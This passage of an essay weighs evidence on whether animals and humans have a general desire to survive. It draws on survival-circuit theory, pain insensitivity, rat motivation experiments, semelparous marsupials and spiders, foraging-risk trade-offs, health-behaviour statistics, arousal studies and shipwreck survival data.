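These results fit a general account by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), he argues that mammals share a set of "survival circuits", with at least one each for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He thinks even defence probably has more than one circuit. Each circuit has its own triggers, some innate and some learned. A rat's defence circuits respond to the smell of a predator, other rats' warning calls, very loud noises and bright open spaces. The circuits for hunger and thirst respond to other signals.

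The name "survival circuits" could mislead, because LeDoux's list includes circuits for reproduction, and many animals die to reproduce. He named the circuits for their function, which he traces back to single-celled organisms.

LeDoux also denies that these circuits produce feelings directly. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he argues that humans inherited a circuit that detects threats and starts a defence, while conscious fear comes from thinking in the cortex. On this view, SM's brainstem could have started the gasping and the racing heart, and her cortex could have interpreted them as signs that she was dying. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino disagrees about the word "fear". In *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name*, he argues that it should name the state that drives an animal to defend itself, whether or not the animal feels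 anything. A fleeing salmon would then be afraid, though of the predator rather than of death, as Navarrete and Fessler said.

Other researchers have found more unity in defence than LeDoux's list suggests. In 1988 the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed that an animal's defences depend on how close it is to being caught. They distinguished three stages:

- Before an encounter, when a rat leaves its nest for a place where predators sometimes hunt, it explores cautiously and eats larger meals on fewer trips.
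- After it detects a predator, it freezes.
- When the predator is about to strike or has touched it, it leaps, runs or fights.

*Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* matches the stages to anxiety, fear and panic, and attributes them to different but interacting circuits. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, a 2025 review, keeps the stages and places the limpness of a captured animal at the end of the sequence, as a last resort when struggling has failed. It also stresses that closeness in Fanselow and Lester's theory depends on the time a predator would need to reach its prey as well as on distance.

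Humans show a similar change. *Assessing Panic* describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Dean Mobbs and colleagues in which a virtual predator chased people lying in a brain scanner. When the predator was far away, their brain activity was mostly in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in weighing risks. As the predator came closer, the activity moved towards the brainstem. The predator could give people electric shocks but could not kill them, so the experiment showed how their brain activity changed as they expected pain sooner.

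This scale of closeness is the nearest thing to a common measure of danger that researchers have described. The smell of a fox and the shadow of a hawk can both make a rabbit more likely to flee. *Assessing Panic* extends the scale to threats inside the body, which it places at the smallest possible distance. SM's case doesn't fit a strict version of this scale well, because she didn't respond to outside threats but could still panic. The scale also leaves out slow dangers, since a starving rabbit doesn't behave as though a predator were getting closer.

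### When pain is missing

Pain warns of more kinds of harm than any other signal does. These include burns, cuts, broken bones and infections. A few people are born unable to feel pain, so they offer a natural test of whether knowing about a danger can replace the signal. In 2006 the geneticist James Cox and colleagues described six such children from families in northern Pakistan, all of whom had bitten and injured their lips or tongues when very young. Another boy, who had walked on burning coals as a street performer, died as a teenager after jumping off a roof while playing with friends.

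Small children without pain injure themselves partly because they don't yet know what is harmful, so the bitten tongues are weak evidence of what they wanted. The boy on the roof was old enough to know that a fall can kill, but he is a single case, and boys who feel pain jump off roofs too. Many adults with the condition learn to check their skin for wounds and test bathwater with a thermometer, so knowledge can partly replace pain if people remember to use it.

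The surgeon Paul Brand treated people with leprosy, which destroys nerves in the hands and feet, and found that many of their deformities came from injuries they hadn't felt. He tried to make a substitute for the pain they had lost. In a 1993 memoir written with Philip Yancey, he describes gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light when the wearer pressed too hard. Patients understood the warning but often carried on. Brand's team then connected the sensors to electrodes that gave a shock in the armpit, where patients could still feel pain. Some patients switched the device off when they wanted to force a stuck bolt, and switched it on again afterwards. Brand concluded that a warning has to hurt and that the person must be unable to turn it off.

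Brand, a surgeon, published these recollections of a failed engineering project about two decades after it happened. He reports no comparison group or count of injuries with and without the device, and patients may have ignored it because it was clumsy or gave false alarms. Even if he remembered everything correctly, the patients were risking a damaged hand, and a man who would rather loosen a bolt than protect his finger may behave quite differently when he believes he will die.

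Brand's stories suggest that pain gives people a reason to protect themselves beyond knowing that they are in danger. A warning buzzer motivates a person only to the extent that he already cares about his hand, and at that moment he may care more about the job. Pain also makes him want to stop so that the pain will end. If ordinary caution depends heavily on such signals, people's careful behaviour is weaker evidence of a desire to survive than it seems.

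### Could many defences add up to a desire to survive?

Someone who believes that humans have a desire to survive can accept all these findings and reply that the desire may consist of hunger, thirst, pain, breathlessness and fear working together. A mother's wish for her baby to be well also appears as separate responses to crying, fever and a busy road, and nobody concludes that she lacks the wish. LeDoux's account gives this reply some support, because an active survival circuit suppresses other activities and directs the animal's attention and learning. A hungry rat that smells a cat, for example, stops looking for food, so its responses to hunger and danger do not operate independently.

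But the mother also reads the label on a bottle of medicine, although the bottle sets off none of her usual reactions. A collection of defences deserves the name of a desire to survive if it extends to new dangers in the same way, as Pyszczynski's caution extended to his lump. *The ecology of human fear* uses the term "survival optimization" in its subtitle, and a set of defences could achieve that in familiar surroundings without any such extension. The two possibilities lead to different predictions in unusual cases:

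| Situation | Separate defences only | A desire to survive only |
|---|---|---|
| A person knows of a deadly danger that causes no unpleasant signal | She ignores it | She avoids it |
| She has a bodily alarm that she knows to be false | She panics | She stays calm |
| She faces two equal risks of death, and only one is frightening | She works harder to avoid the frightening one | She works equally hard to avoid both |

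Humans don't fit either column. Healthy volunteers who panic after a breath of carbon dioxide react as we would expect if they had separate defences, although nobody seems to have measured how firmly they believed that the gas was safe. Pilots who check their oxygen supply before take-off, when they feel well, are responding to a danger they know about but can't yet sense. This check is better evidence about a desire to survive than anything they do at 25,000 feet, where a pilot who still wants to live may ignore a warning because lack of oxygen has impaired her judgement. The evidence would be stronger if pilots also made the check when flying alone, with no rule requiring it and nobody grading them.

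The third situation would show how much each part contributes. Researchers could tell people about two hazards with the same chance of death, such as a high ledge and an odourless gas, and measure how much time or money they would give up to avoid each. If people gave up nearly as much for the gas, their wish to avoid death would depend little on bodily alarms. The experiment would be especially useful with people like SM, who don't fear the ledge. If SM gave up as much as other people to avoid both hazards, she would have kept her wish to live despite losing most of her fear.

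Even the first situation is hard to arrange for other animals, because researchers can't tell a rat that a place is deadly. The rat would have to learn this from what happened to other rats there, without feeling anything unpleasant itself. If it then stayed away, researchers would need to make sure it wasn't avoiding the smell of the dead rats.

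## Animal experiments that set survival against food, sex and offspring

Researchers can't tell a rat that a place is deadly, but they can put something unpleasant between the rat and something it wants, and count how often it crosses. In 1924 T. N. Jenkins and C. J. Warden, psychologists at Columbia University, designed a box for this purpose. The rat started in one compartment, and food, water, another rat or a litter of pups was at the far end. A ten-inch tunnel with a floor of electrified wires separated the two. After each crossing the experimenter gave the rat a moment with what it wanted and then carried it back to the start, so it had to take another shock to get more.

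### Crossing a grid for pups, water, food or a mate

Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, reported how many times rats crossed in 20 minutes. The table gives each group's average in the condition where it crossed most.

| What was at the far end | Condition of the rats | Number of rats | Average crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own pups | About 15 hours after giving birth | 10 | 22.4 |
| Water | One day without water | 20 | 20.4 |
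| Food | Three days without food | 20 | 18.2 |
| A mate | Males after a day without females, females in heat | 41 | 13.8 |
| A new place to explore | Well fed and watered | 20 | 6.0 |

Pups come above water and food, but the top three scores are too close together to support any order, so they don't show that rats care more about their offspring than about staying alive. Warden calculated only a 70% chance that mothers really cross more often than thirsty rats, and a 76% chance that thirsty rats really cross more often than hungry ones.

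The mothers had also given birth in the small cage at the far end of the box, so they may have been trying to get home as well as to reach their pups. When other mothers gave birth elsewhere and the experimenters moved the litter to the box, they averaged only 11.6 crossings. Warden thought the move had disturbed these mothers and that exploring the unfamiliar surroundings interfered with caring for their pups. He may have been right, but an average of 11.6 would rank pups below a mate.

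The rats got very little for each crossing. A hungry rat got a nibble of food, a thirsty one licked a damp nozzle, and the experimenters didn't let any pair finish mating. A sniff at her pups may satisfy a mother more than a nibble satisfies a hungry rat, or it may make her keener to go back. Either effect would change the number of crossings even if the rats had wanted the rewards equally to begin with.

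The main flaw for the question of survival is that nothing in the box could kill a rat, so the mothers accepted pain for their pups without risking their lives. The current was weak, at 0.047 milliamperes, and every rat had crossed once with the shock on before the count began.

Thirsty and hungry rats would die if they never got water or food, yet they crossed less often as they came closer to death. The average for water fell from 20.4 crossings after one day without it to 7.2 after six. Males crossed 19.1 times for food after four days of starvation but 9.8 times after eight. The number of crossings is therefore a poor measure of how much a rat needs something to stay alive. The fall doesn't show that the rats wanted food or water less, since they were probably too weak to keep crossing.

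Warden defined a drive as a tendency to approach or avoid a particular kind of thing, such as food or a mate. The box could not have detected a drive to survive, even if rats had one, because experimenters could not put continued life at the end of a tunnel.

### Rats that starve and mice that ignore foxes

An animal can starve with food in front of it if something else is more rewarding. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats two levers for an hour a day, their only chance to eat. One lever delivered food and the other sent a small current through an electrode in the rat's brain. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control appetite, pressed the current lever so much that some would have starved if the experiment had continued. Rats with electrodes in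 the septal area, further forward, generally got enough food.

The one-hour limit matters because time spent at one lever left less time for the other. A rat would have needed to foresee that an hour without eating today would leave it weaker tomorrow. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had let rats stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks, with food always available, and they kept eating. Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment therefore shows only that stimulation can override hunger when a rat has little time for both.

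The current may also have given the rats the pleasure they usually get from eating. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when researchers stimulated its hypothalamus would also press a lever many times for the same stimulation. Going without food often made rats press more. If the current felt like a very good meal, hunger would have kept a rat pressing the lever instead of eating, until it starved. The electrode would have supplied the pleasure of eating, which is a proxy for getting nutrients, without the nutrients themselves.

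In more recent experiments, researchers can make a mouse hungry even if it has just eaten. They switch on its AgRP neurons, a small group of nerve cells in the hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is short of energy. Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, used these neurons to test hunger against thirst, anxiety, fear and the company of other mice. Hungry mice were more willing to go where they smelled a fox, and less interested in water or another mouse, but often only if food was available.

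Michael Krashes, who led the work, told Medical Xpress (*Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear*, 2016) that animals survived if they consistently picked the right motivation for the moment. This fits natural hunger well, but not a well-fed mouse whose AgRP neurons a researcher has switched on. The neurons drive the mouse to look for food whether or not it is short of energy, so a well-fed mouse gains nothing from any danger it accepts on the way.

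Hunger might lead animals to take these risks by outweighing their fear or by reducing it. In *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, mice that had gone 24 hours without food showed less anxiety in an open arena and on a raised maze than mice that had fasted for 12 hours or not at all. Activating the AgRP neurons also made fed mice less anxious, and silencing them in fasted mice weakened the effect of the fast. So a hungry mouse near a fox may be less afraid than a fed mouse would be, rather than equally afraid but hungry enough to take the risk. In that case, its behaviour would not support the conflict argument, which assumes that hunger outweighed a strong fear.

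### Males that die after mating

Antechinuses are small, mouse-like marsupials that live in Australian forests. A wild male mates during a single season at about 11 months old and dies within two or three weeks. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) describes how testosterone rises as the male matures and his body then loses its usual control over stress hormones. His immune system fails, his muscles waste away and he bleeds internally. He stops making sperm before the season starts and relies on stored sperm for matings that can last 12 to 14 hours each.

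A male antechinus never has a choice between mating and living to a second season, though he looks as if he gives up his life for sex. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that males die however many females they mate with. Males that never mate die too. Only castrated males survive, because castration removes most of their testosterone.

Zaid, Rainsford and colleagues (2024), in *Semelparous marsupials reduce sleep for sex*, studied how much sleep male dusky antechinuses give up to breed before they die. They fitted activity recorders to ten males and five females in outdoor enclosures, and recorded brain activity in four males to check that still animals were asleep. Males and females were equally active before the breeding season. During it, the males moved more and slept less, while the females did not change. According to Sleep Review, the males lost about three hours of sleep a night for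 three weeks, and one halved his sleep. Males whose testosterone rose more also became more active.

The males lost this sleep while living alone, without females to court or rivals to fight, so they were not giving up a night's rest for a particular chance to mate. Testosterone probably made them restless, and in the wild a restless male meets more females. Zaid and colleagues also found that wild male agile antechinuses, a related species, had less oxalic acid in their blood during the breeding season, which is a sign of lost sleep in rats and humans. This evidence is weaker because the average fall in males did not clearly differ from the fall in females. Sleep loss alone doesn't seem to be what kills the males. Live Science's *Tiny male marsupials sacrifice sleep for a chance at sex* reports that only two of the ten captive males died at the end of the season.

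Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez attribute the males' collapse to competition among males. Females mate with several males, and the dominant males, which father the most young, also die the fastest. A high risk of soon dying from something else does not explain the collapse, because females share the males' nests and habitat, and some females live to breed in a second year.

The male redback spider's behaviour looks much more like a choice. While mating, he somersaults onto the female's fangs, and she often eats him. The biologist Maydianne Andrade found in the 1990s that males who were eaten mated for longer and fertilised more eggs than males who survived, and that a female who had eaten one male was less likely to accept another. Whether she eats him depends partly on how hungry she is, so some males survive the somersault.

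Andrade thought the male lost little by being eaten, because most males die while searching for a mate and a survivor would probably not find a second one. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez cite researchers who doubt this explanation, since males would hardly need such extreme ways of keeping rivals out if females were so hard to find. But being eaten could give a male more offspring even if second mates were easy to find. Suppose a surviving male fertilises 40% of a female's eggs and a male who is eaten fertilises 90%. Even if the survivor always found a second female and fertilised 40% of her eggs too, his total would equal only 80% of one female's eggs. The tips of his mating organs also usually break off inside the first female, so he is unlikely to fertilise as many of a second female's eggs.

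The male redback prolongs his life while the female eats him by drawing his vital organs towards the front of his body. She starts from the other end, so he can go on transferring sperm. Selection has favoured his survival for the few extra minutes in which it helps him to reproduce.

### How much danger parents accept

Hamilton's rule implies that parents should accept more danger when more of their offspring are at stake, and less when they can expect to have many more later. Cameron Ghalambor and Thomas Martin tested this in 2001 with five pairs of similar songbird species, with one of each pair living in Arizona and the other in Argentina. The Argentinian birds lay fewer eggs and are more likely to survive to breed again. Near the nests, the researchers simulated a hawk, which kills adult birds, and a jay, which takes eggs and nestlings. Parents visit the nest less when a predator is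 near, either to avoid being caught or to avoid giving the nest away. The Argentinian parents cut their visits more than the Arizonan parents did in response to the hawk, and less in response to the jay.

So the birds that had more breeding seasons ahead of them took more care of themselves. But we can't tell from the comparison whether the Argentinian birds were more afraid of hawks, less eager to feed their young, or both. They also differ from the Arizonan birds in other ways, such as the predators they usually meet.

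Comparing broods of different sizes within one species avoids some of these problems. Male three-spined sticklebacks guard eggs that females leave in their nests, and males with more eggs defend them more boldly against a model of an egg-eating fish. This could be because bolder males attract more females. Researchers can rule that out by moving eggs or chicks between nests. Some of these experiments in birds have found that parents with enlarged broods take more risks, while others have found no difference.

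Parents often seem to become braver as their young get older, which also fits the rule, since an older chick is more likely to survive to breed. In the 1980s Richard Knight and Stanley Temple found a simpler explanation for some of these results. The parents had apparently learned that people were easy to drive off, because researchers usually visited the same nest repeatedly and left each time the parents attacked. When Knight and Temple compared nests they had visited only once, they found no increase in bravery with the age of the young.

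Some spider mothers care for their young in ways that almost always kill them. Females of the wolf spider *Geolycosa domifex* lay their first eggs in a sealed burrow when they are about three years old. They have to open the burrow to let the young out and, according to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, wasps then kill more than 99% of the mothers. A mother who kept the burrow shut might live longer, but her young would be trapped. She has presumably never opened a burrow before, so she can't have learned that wasps usually kill mothers who do. The black lace-weaver spider lets her first brood eat her, and more of her young survive than if she didn't.

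Reproduction usually does less harm to mammals. *Costs of Reproduction and Terminal Investment by Females in a Semelparous Marsupial* describes brown antechinus mothers that weigh around 20 grams and feed litters that weigh about 100 grams in total by weaning. The mothers use up their fat and lose weight, and in a typical population only 10–15% of the breeding females are breeding for a second time. Neuroscience News' *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities* describes an experiment in which hunger made virgin female mice attack pups that they would normally leave alone. These females had no young of their own, so the result doesn't show what a hungry mother would do.

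### Why the more dangerous place may be safer

A mouse that never leaves shelter to look for food will starve, so going out can help it survive even though it seems to put eating ahead of safety. *Agouti-related peptide neural circuits mediate adaptive behaviors in the starved state* (2016) describes how starving rodents look for food in places where predators are more likely to catch them. A well-fed mouse has no need to take that risk, but if a starving mouse has a 30% chance of dying of hunger tonight in its burrow and a 5% chance of being caught outside, where there is plenty to eat, going out is much safer.

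The same can be true of an animal that has enough to eat but needs to grow. Suppose a young fish has to gain 10 grams before it is large enough to breed, and it can feed in either of two patches:

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death per day | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Growth per day | 1 g | 2 g |
| Days needed to grow 10 g | 10 | 5 |
| Approximate risk of dying before then | 0.10 | 0.075 |

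Patch B is 50% more dangerous per day, but the fish spends only half as many days there. (The exact total risks are slightly lower, at 0.096 for patch A and 0.073 for patch B, because a fish that dies on the first day can't die on the second.) A fish that always chose the patch with the lower daily risk would choose patch A and be less likely to reach breeding size.

The ecologists Earl Werner and James Gilliam published the general rule in 1984. If μ is the risk of death per day and g is the growth per day, a fish that needs to gain G grams will take G/g days. Its risk of dying on the way is therefore about

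μ × G/g = G × (μ/g)

G is the same in both patches, so the fish should choose the patch with the lower μ/g, the risk of death per gram of growth. This ratio is 0.01 in patch A and 0.0075 in patch B. Patch B remains the better choice until the daily risk of death there reaches 0.02.

The simple rule applies to young animals that have to reach a certain size, have no deadline for reaching it, and live in a population of steady size. If the fish must be large enough before winter, or if the population is growing so that early offspring count for more, fast growth is worth some extra risk. An adult that has finished growing gains nothing from patch B's extra food, and should choose patch A if there is enough food there to live on.

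Werner, Gilliam and their colleagues had already tested the general idea with bluegill sunfish in a Michigan pond. They divided the pond and put largemouth bass, which eat small bluegills, in one half. The smallest bluegills in that half spent more time in the vegetation near the edge than those in the other half, although they could find food about three times as fast in open water. They also grew 27% less over the season. Bluegills too large for the bass to swallow fed in the open in both halves. This shows that small fish give up growth for safety, but it doesn't test whether they do so at the rate the rule predicts.

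Gilliam and Douglas Fraser made a more exact test in 1987. They gave young minnows a refuge and two feeding areas, one with more predators than the other. From the death rates in each area, they calculated how much extra food should draw the minnows to the more dangerous one. The minnows switched at about the predicted amount. Craig Dahlgren and David Eggleston later studied young Nassau groupers in the Bahamas, which live among algae when small and move out as they grow. For each unit of growth, the smallest fish had a lower risk of death in the algae, while larger ones had a lower risk outside, so the fish move roughly when the rule predicts. But the researchers estimated the danger partly by tethering fish in each place and counting how many disappeared. A tethered fish can't flee, which may exaggerate the danger more in one place than in the other.

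Fish respond to proxies, such as the smell of a predator and the sight of food. Like mothers at a river, they don't do this calculation.

### What the animals wanted

The redback and the burrowing spider clearly sacrifice survival by doing something that shortens their lives but leaves them more offspring. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats also sacrificed survival, but they gained no offspring. A starving mouse that goes near a fox and a young fish that feeds in patch B usually improve their chances of survival, even though both look reckless. The male antechinus neither sacrifices his survival nor improves it, since he would die whatever he did. The same is true of Warden's mothers, because their lives were never in danger.

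An animal can act in a way that helps it survive without wanting to survive. A fish in patch B may be following its appetite, and a fish in patch A may be acting on its fear of bass. The redback's somersault doesn't show that he lacks a desire to survive either, because a spider that has never mated has no obvious way of knowing that the somersault will be fatal. Neither case supports premise 3 of the conflict argument, that the animal understood the risk, and the animal could hardly have learned from its own experience that it might die.

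When researchers destroyed the AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, in adult mice, the mice stopped eating and starved even though they had food. If they had also wanted to stay alive, and had known that food would keep them alive, they would have had a second reason to eat. But the experiment is an imperfect test of that desire, because losing these neurons seems to do more than remove hunger. Later work found that it also leaves another part of the brain overactive, which suppresses eating, perhaps by making the mice feel sick, and that a drug that calms this area can keep them eating. A person with severe nausea may also refuse food while wanting very much to live, though she can say why she ought to eat. Nobody has found a way for a mouse to show that it knows food keeps it alive.

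## Human choices between survival and other wants

Most smokers know that cigarettes kill people, so their smoking is better evidence about a desire to survive than a hungry mouse going past a fox to find food. The conflict argument depends on cases like smoking because it assumes that people who risk their lives for appetite, sex or children understand the risk, and that any desire they had to survive did not stop them.

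### Deaths that follow from people's own decisions

Keeney (2008), in *Personal Decisions Are the Leading Cause of Death*, estimated that people could have avoided over a million of the 2.4 million deaths in the United States in 2000, or about 45%, by choosing a readily available alternative. The share was about 55% among people aged 15 to 64, and 66% for deaths from cancer. In more than 94% of the avoidable deaths, the person who died had made the decision. The psychologist Dan Ariely mentions smoking, lack of exercise and crime among the decisions Keeney counted.

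Other estimates are similar. Population Reference Bureau's *Up to half of all premature (or early) deaths* describes an analysis that traced 48% of American deaths in 2010 to behaviour and other preventable causes, the same share as in 1990. Keeney and Palley (2013), in *Decision Strategies to Reduce Teenage and Young Adult Deaths*, estimated that better choices could prevent about 20,000 of the 35,000 annual deaths among Americans aged 15 to 24.

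The share of deaths caused by people's own decisions is poor evidence that humans inherit only a weak desire to survive, because it has changed so much. Keeney estimated it at roughly 5% in 1900 and 20–25% in 1950. Human genes can't have changed enough in that time to explain the rise. By 1950, medicine and clean water had prevented many other early deaths, and Americans had acquired cars and cheap cigarettes. Suppose 100 people die in a town one year, five of them because of their own decisions. If better sanitation saves 80 of the other 95, those five will make up a quarter of the remaining deaths, even though nobody has become more reckless.

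Keeney also counted a death whether or not the person had ever thought about dying. A man who eats badly for 40 years eats more than 40,000 meals, and no single meal kills him. One cigarette also does little harm. Researchers at University College London estimated in 2024 that each cigarette shortens a smoker's life by about 20 minutes on average. At that rate, a man who smokes 20 a day for 40 years loses about 11 years of life, though he never makes a single choice to give up all those years.

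### Habits after a heart attack

The danger of unhealthy habits is much harder to overlook after a heart attack. In 2013 Koon Teo and colleagues published results from PURE, a study of about 154,000 adults in 17 countries. About 7,500 of them had coronary heart disease or had survived a stroke, typically four or five years earlier. Of these, 18.5% still smoked, 39% ate a healthy diet and 35% were very active. Only 4.3% did well on all three measures, and 14.3% did badly on all three.

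Later American figures are no better overall. *Trends in unhealthy lifestyle factors in US NHANES respondents with cardiovascular disease* reports that 22.7% of adults with cardiovascular disease smoked in 1999–2000 and 21.8% in 2017–2018. Over roughly the same period, smoking among all American adults fell from 23% to 14%, and by 2023 it was about 11%. The paper also reports that obesity among adults with cardiovascular disease rose from 32% to 48%, although the share with a poor diet fell from 47.5% to 37.5%.

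Comparisons between patients and healthy people also suggest that illness may make little difference to people's habits. *Adherence to Heart-Healthy Behaviors in a Sample of the U.S. Population* found that 7% of people with coronary heart disease followed national advice on smoking, exercise, and fruit and vegetables, compared with 5% of people without the disease. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of healthy lifestyle behaviors among individuals with and without cardiovascular diseases*, found that fewer than one in ten of 40,490 Chinese adults had all four healthy habits they measured. Bailey, Phad and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of 3 Healthy Lifestyle Behaviors Among US Adults*, even found that stroke survivors were less likely than other adults to eat fruit and vegetables every day.

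But people with bad habits are more likely to have a heart attack or stroke in the first place. Suppose 2% of the American heart patients had followed all the advice before they fell ill, and 7% did afterwards. That share would have more than tripled, but the patients would still be only slightly more likely than healthy people to follow it all. A survey that questions people only once can't reveal such a change.

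In the PURE study, about half of the patients who had ever smoked had stopped, though some may have done so before they fell ill. The share was 75% in rich countries and 38% in the poorest ones. The gap is probably due to people in poor countries getting less advice and help with quitting, since they are unlikely to care only half as much about living.

Heart patients who keep smoking are better evidence for the sceptic. Julia Critchley and Simon Capewell reviewed 20 studies in 2003 and found that patients who quit had a 36% lower risk of dying than those who didn't, though the quitters may also have looked after themselves better in other ways. If the whole difference is due to quitting, a patient with a 20% risk of dying in the next five years could reduce it to about 13%. That is a large benefit, and most patients have heard about it from a doctor.

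About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit. About half try in any given year, and fewer than one in ten succeed. Someone who keeps trying to quit wants to live, but he also craves nicotine, and the craving comes back every day. His smoking doesn't mean he has concluded that it is worth more to him than his life.

### Sexual arousal and risk

Sexual arousal comes and goes quickly, so researchers can compare the same person's answers with and without it. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male students in Berkeley. For the main comparison, 24 of them answered the same questions on different days, once while masturbating to erotic pictures and once or twice while unaroused. Answers ran from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes".

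| Question | Average when unaroused | Average when aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Can a woman get pregnant even if you withdraw in time? | 92 | 92 |
| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use one even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |

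Arousal made the men less willing to protect themselves, but it didn't make them forget the dangers. This supports the assumption that people understand the risks they take, or at least supports it better than overeating does. But none of these questions was about dying, and the men only said what they would do.

Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, noticed a possible flaw in the experiment. The aroused men had to switch between three panels on a laptop while masturbating, so they may have answered carelessly. Careless answers drift towards the middle of a scale, which could explain the fall from 88 to 69. But careless answering should also have lowered the scores on pregnancy and disease, and those scores didn't fall.

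Imhoff and Schmidt's two experiments, with 84 and 86 people, used recorded erotic stories instead. Arousal made both men and women say they were more likely to do unusual or risky sexual things, but no more likely to misbehave in other ways. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis with 91 participants, also found an effect, though smaller than the original study's.

The Psychologist describes an experiment in which pornographic clips increased people's intentions to have unprotected sex. The final sample of 80 women and 33 men excluded anyone the clips didn't arouse enough, so the group that watched the clips may have differed from the other group in more than what they had watched.

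The one clear failure to replicate Ariely and Loewenstein's result may not be a fair test. Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, showed 140 people either an erotic film or scenes of nature and found no difference between the groups in what they were willing to do. But their questions concerned coercive and unusual sex rather than condoms. The film also raised arousal only to about the middle of the scale, whereas Ariely and Loewenstein's men could answer only while they rated their arousal at 75% or more.

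For *The presence of an attractive woman elevates testosterone and physical risk taking* (2010), Richard Ronay and William von Hippel directly observed young male skateboarders. The men took more risks with their tricks in front of an attractive woman than in front of a man. They landed more tricks and also crashed more. According to InThinking, a teaching site, the sample was 96 Australian men with an average age between 21 and 22.

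According to the University of Queensland (2010), testosterone in the men's saliva helped explain the extra risks. But the researchers measured the hormone and did not administer it, so it may have risen with the men's excitement. Nobody seems to have repeated the skateboarding experiment. The two most similar studies, described by Crosby and colleagues, used blackjack. In one, attractive faces made men in particular play more riskily. In the other, sexual arousal had this effect on both men and women.

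A crash at a skate park usually causes only a few bruises, but when sex has carried a serious risk of death, many people have changed their sexual behaviour. New HIV infections among gay men in San Francisco fell steeply in the mid-1980s, partly because many gave up unprotected sex once they learned how the virus spread. In 2012 the economist Emily Oster found that people in Africa changed their sexual behaviour more in response to HIV where they could otherwise expect to live longer. We would expect this if people were weighing the years they stood to lose, but not if sexual desire usually made them forget about death.

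### Pain and danger for relatives and strangers

Hamilton's rule implies that people should make greater sacrifices for closer relatives. In 2007 Elainie Madsen and colleagues tested this by asking people to sit against a wall without a chair, a position that soon hurts the thighs. The longer they held it, the more money or goods a particular relative received. British participants generally held it longer for a parent or sibling than for an aunt or cousin. Zulu participants in South Africa also held it longer for closer relatives overall, although the pattern was less regular.

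The experiment shows that people will bear more pain for closer kin. It doesn't show how much risk of death they would accept, because sore thighs aren't life-threatening and the relatives gained little.

Kidney donors do accept such a risk, though it is now very small. About 3 in 10,000 American donors died within three months of the operation in the 1990s and 2000s, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 in the decade to 2022. The mother at the river faced a risk at least two thousand times as great. A woman could want very much to live and still give her son a kidney, so her donation is weak evidence of how strong that want is. Parents who run into burning houses would be better evidence, but nobody records how many stay outside.

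Some people accept great danger for strangers, which Hamilton's rule doesn't favour unless they can expect something in return. The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to people in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to save others, and about one in five of its medallists died in the attempt. In 2014 David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected statements from 51 medallists and asked readers to judge how the medallists had decided to act. The readers thought most had acted quickly and on intuition. If a rescuer jumped in before he thought about drowning, a desire to survive had little chance to influence him. But rescuers may also say they acted without thinking because they are modest.

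### Who survives a shipwreck

A man who gives up his lifeboat seat on a sinking ship may die so that a stranger can live. The Titanic is the usual example of men doing this. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, the Titanic had 2,207 people on board and took two hours and 40 minutes to sink in 1912. Three years later, a German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania, which had 1,949 people on board and sank in 18 minutes. Overall survival rates were fairly similar, at 31.3% on the Titanic and 38.5% on the Lusitania.

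Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, compared who survived the sinkings of the Titanic and the Lusitania. Women and children were much more likely than men to survive on the Titanic, while young, fit adults were more likely to survive on the Lusitania. Torgler told Science News that "the key is time". On this view, people in sudden danger first try to save themselves, and a norm such as "women and children first" influences them only if they have time to think.

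Two ships are too few to support a general rule, and these two differed in more than speed. The Lusitania leaned so far to one side that the crew couldn't launch many of its lifeboats, so strength and luck probably mattered more there. Frey and colleagues had already published much of the Titanic material, as they acknowledged in a correction, so their two papers on that ship aren't independent evidence.

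In *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, Elinder and Erixson (2012) examined 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. Excluding the Titanic and the Lusitania, 17.9% of the women and 34.6% of the men survived. Women were clearly more likely to survive than men on only two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and HMS Birkenhead. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and only nine of 16 captains went down with their ships.

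How fast a ship sank made no clear difference to women's chances of survival relative to men's. Women survived at a higher rate than men on the Birkenhead, which sank quickly. On the ferry Estonia, which Elinder and Erixson class as a slow disaster, 22% of the men survived but only 5.4% of the women.

Elinder and Erixson concluded that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in shipwrecks. However, women could have died more often than men even if no man pushed past them. Men are stronger on average and can move faster through a tilting corridor, and in the nineteenth century women wore heavier clothes and were less likely to be able to swim. Elinder and Erixson took only a large gap between men's and women's survival rates as evidence of selfishness, but they could not calculate how large a gap strength alone would produce. The gap narrowed after the First World War, which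 fits an explanation based on clothing and swimming ability.

The men on the Titanic may not have sacrificed themselves as freely as in the usual story. The captain ordered women and children first, and officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. The first lifeboats left partly empty, and many passengers thought at first that the ship was safer than a small boat at night, so a man who stood back then wasn't knowingly choosing to die.

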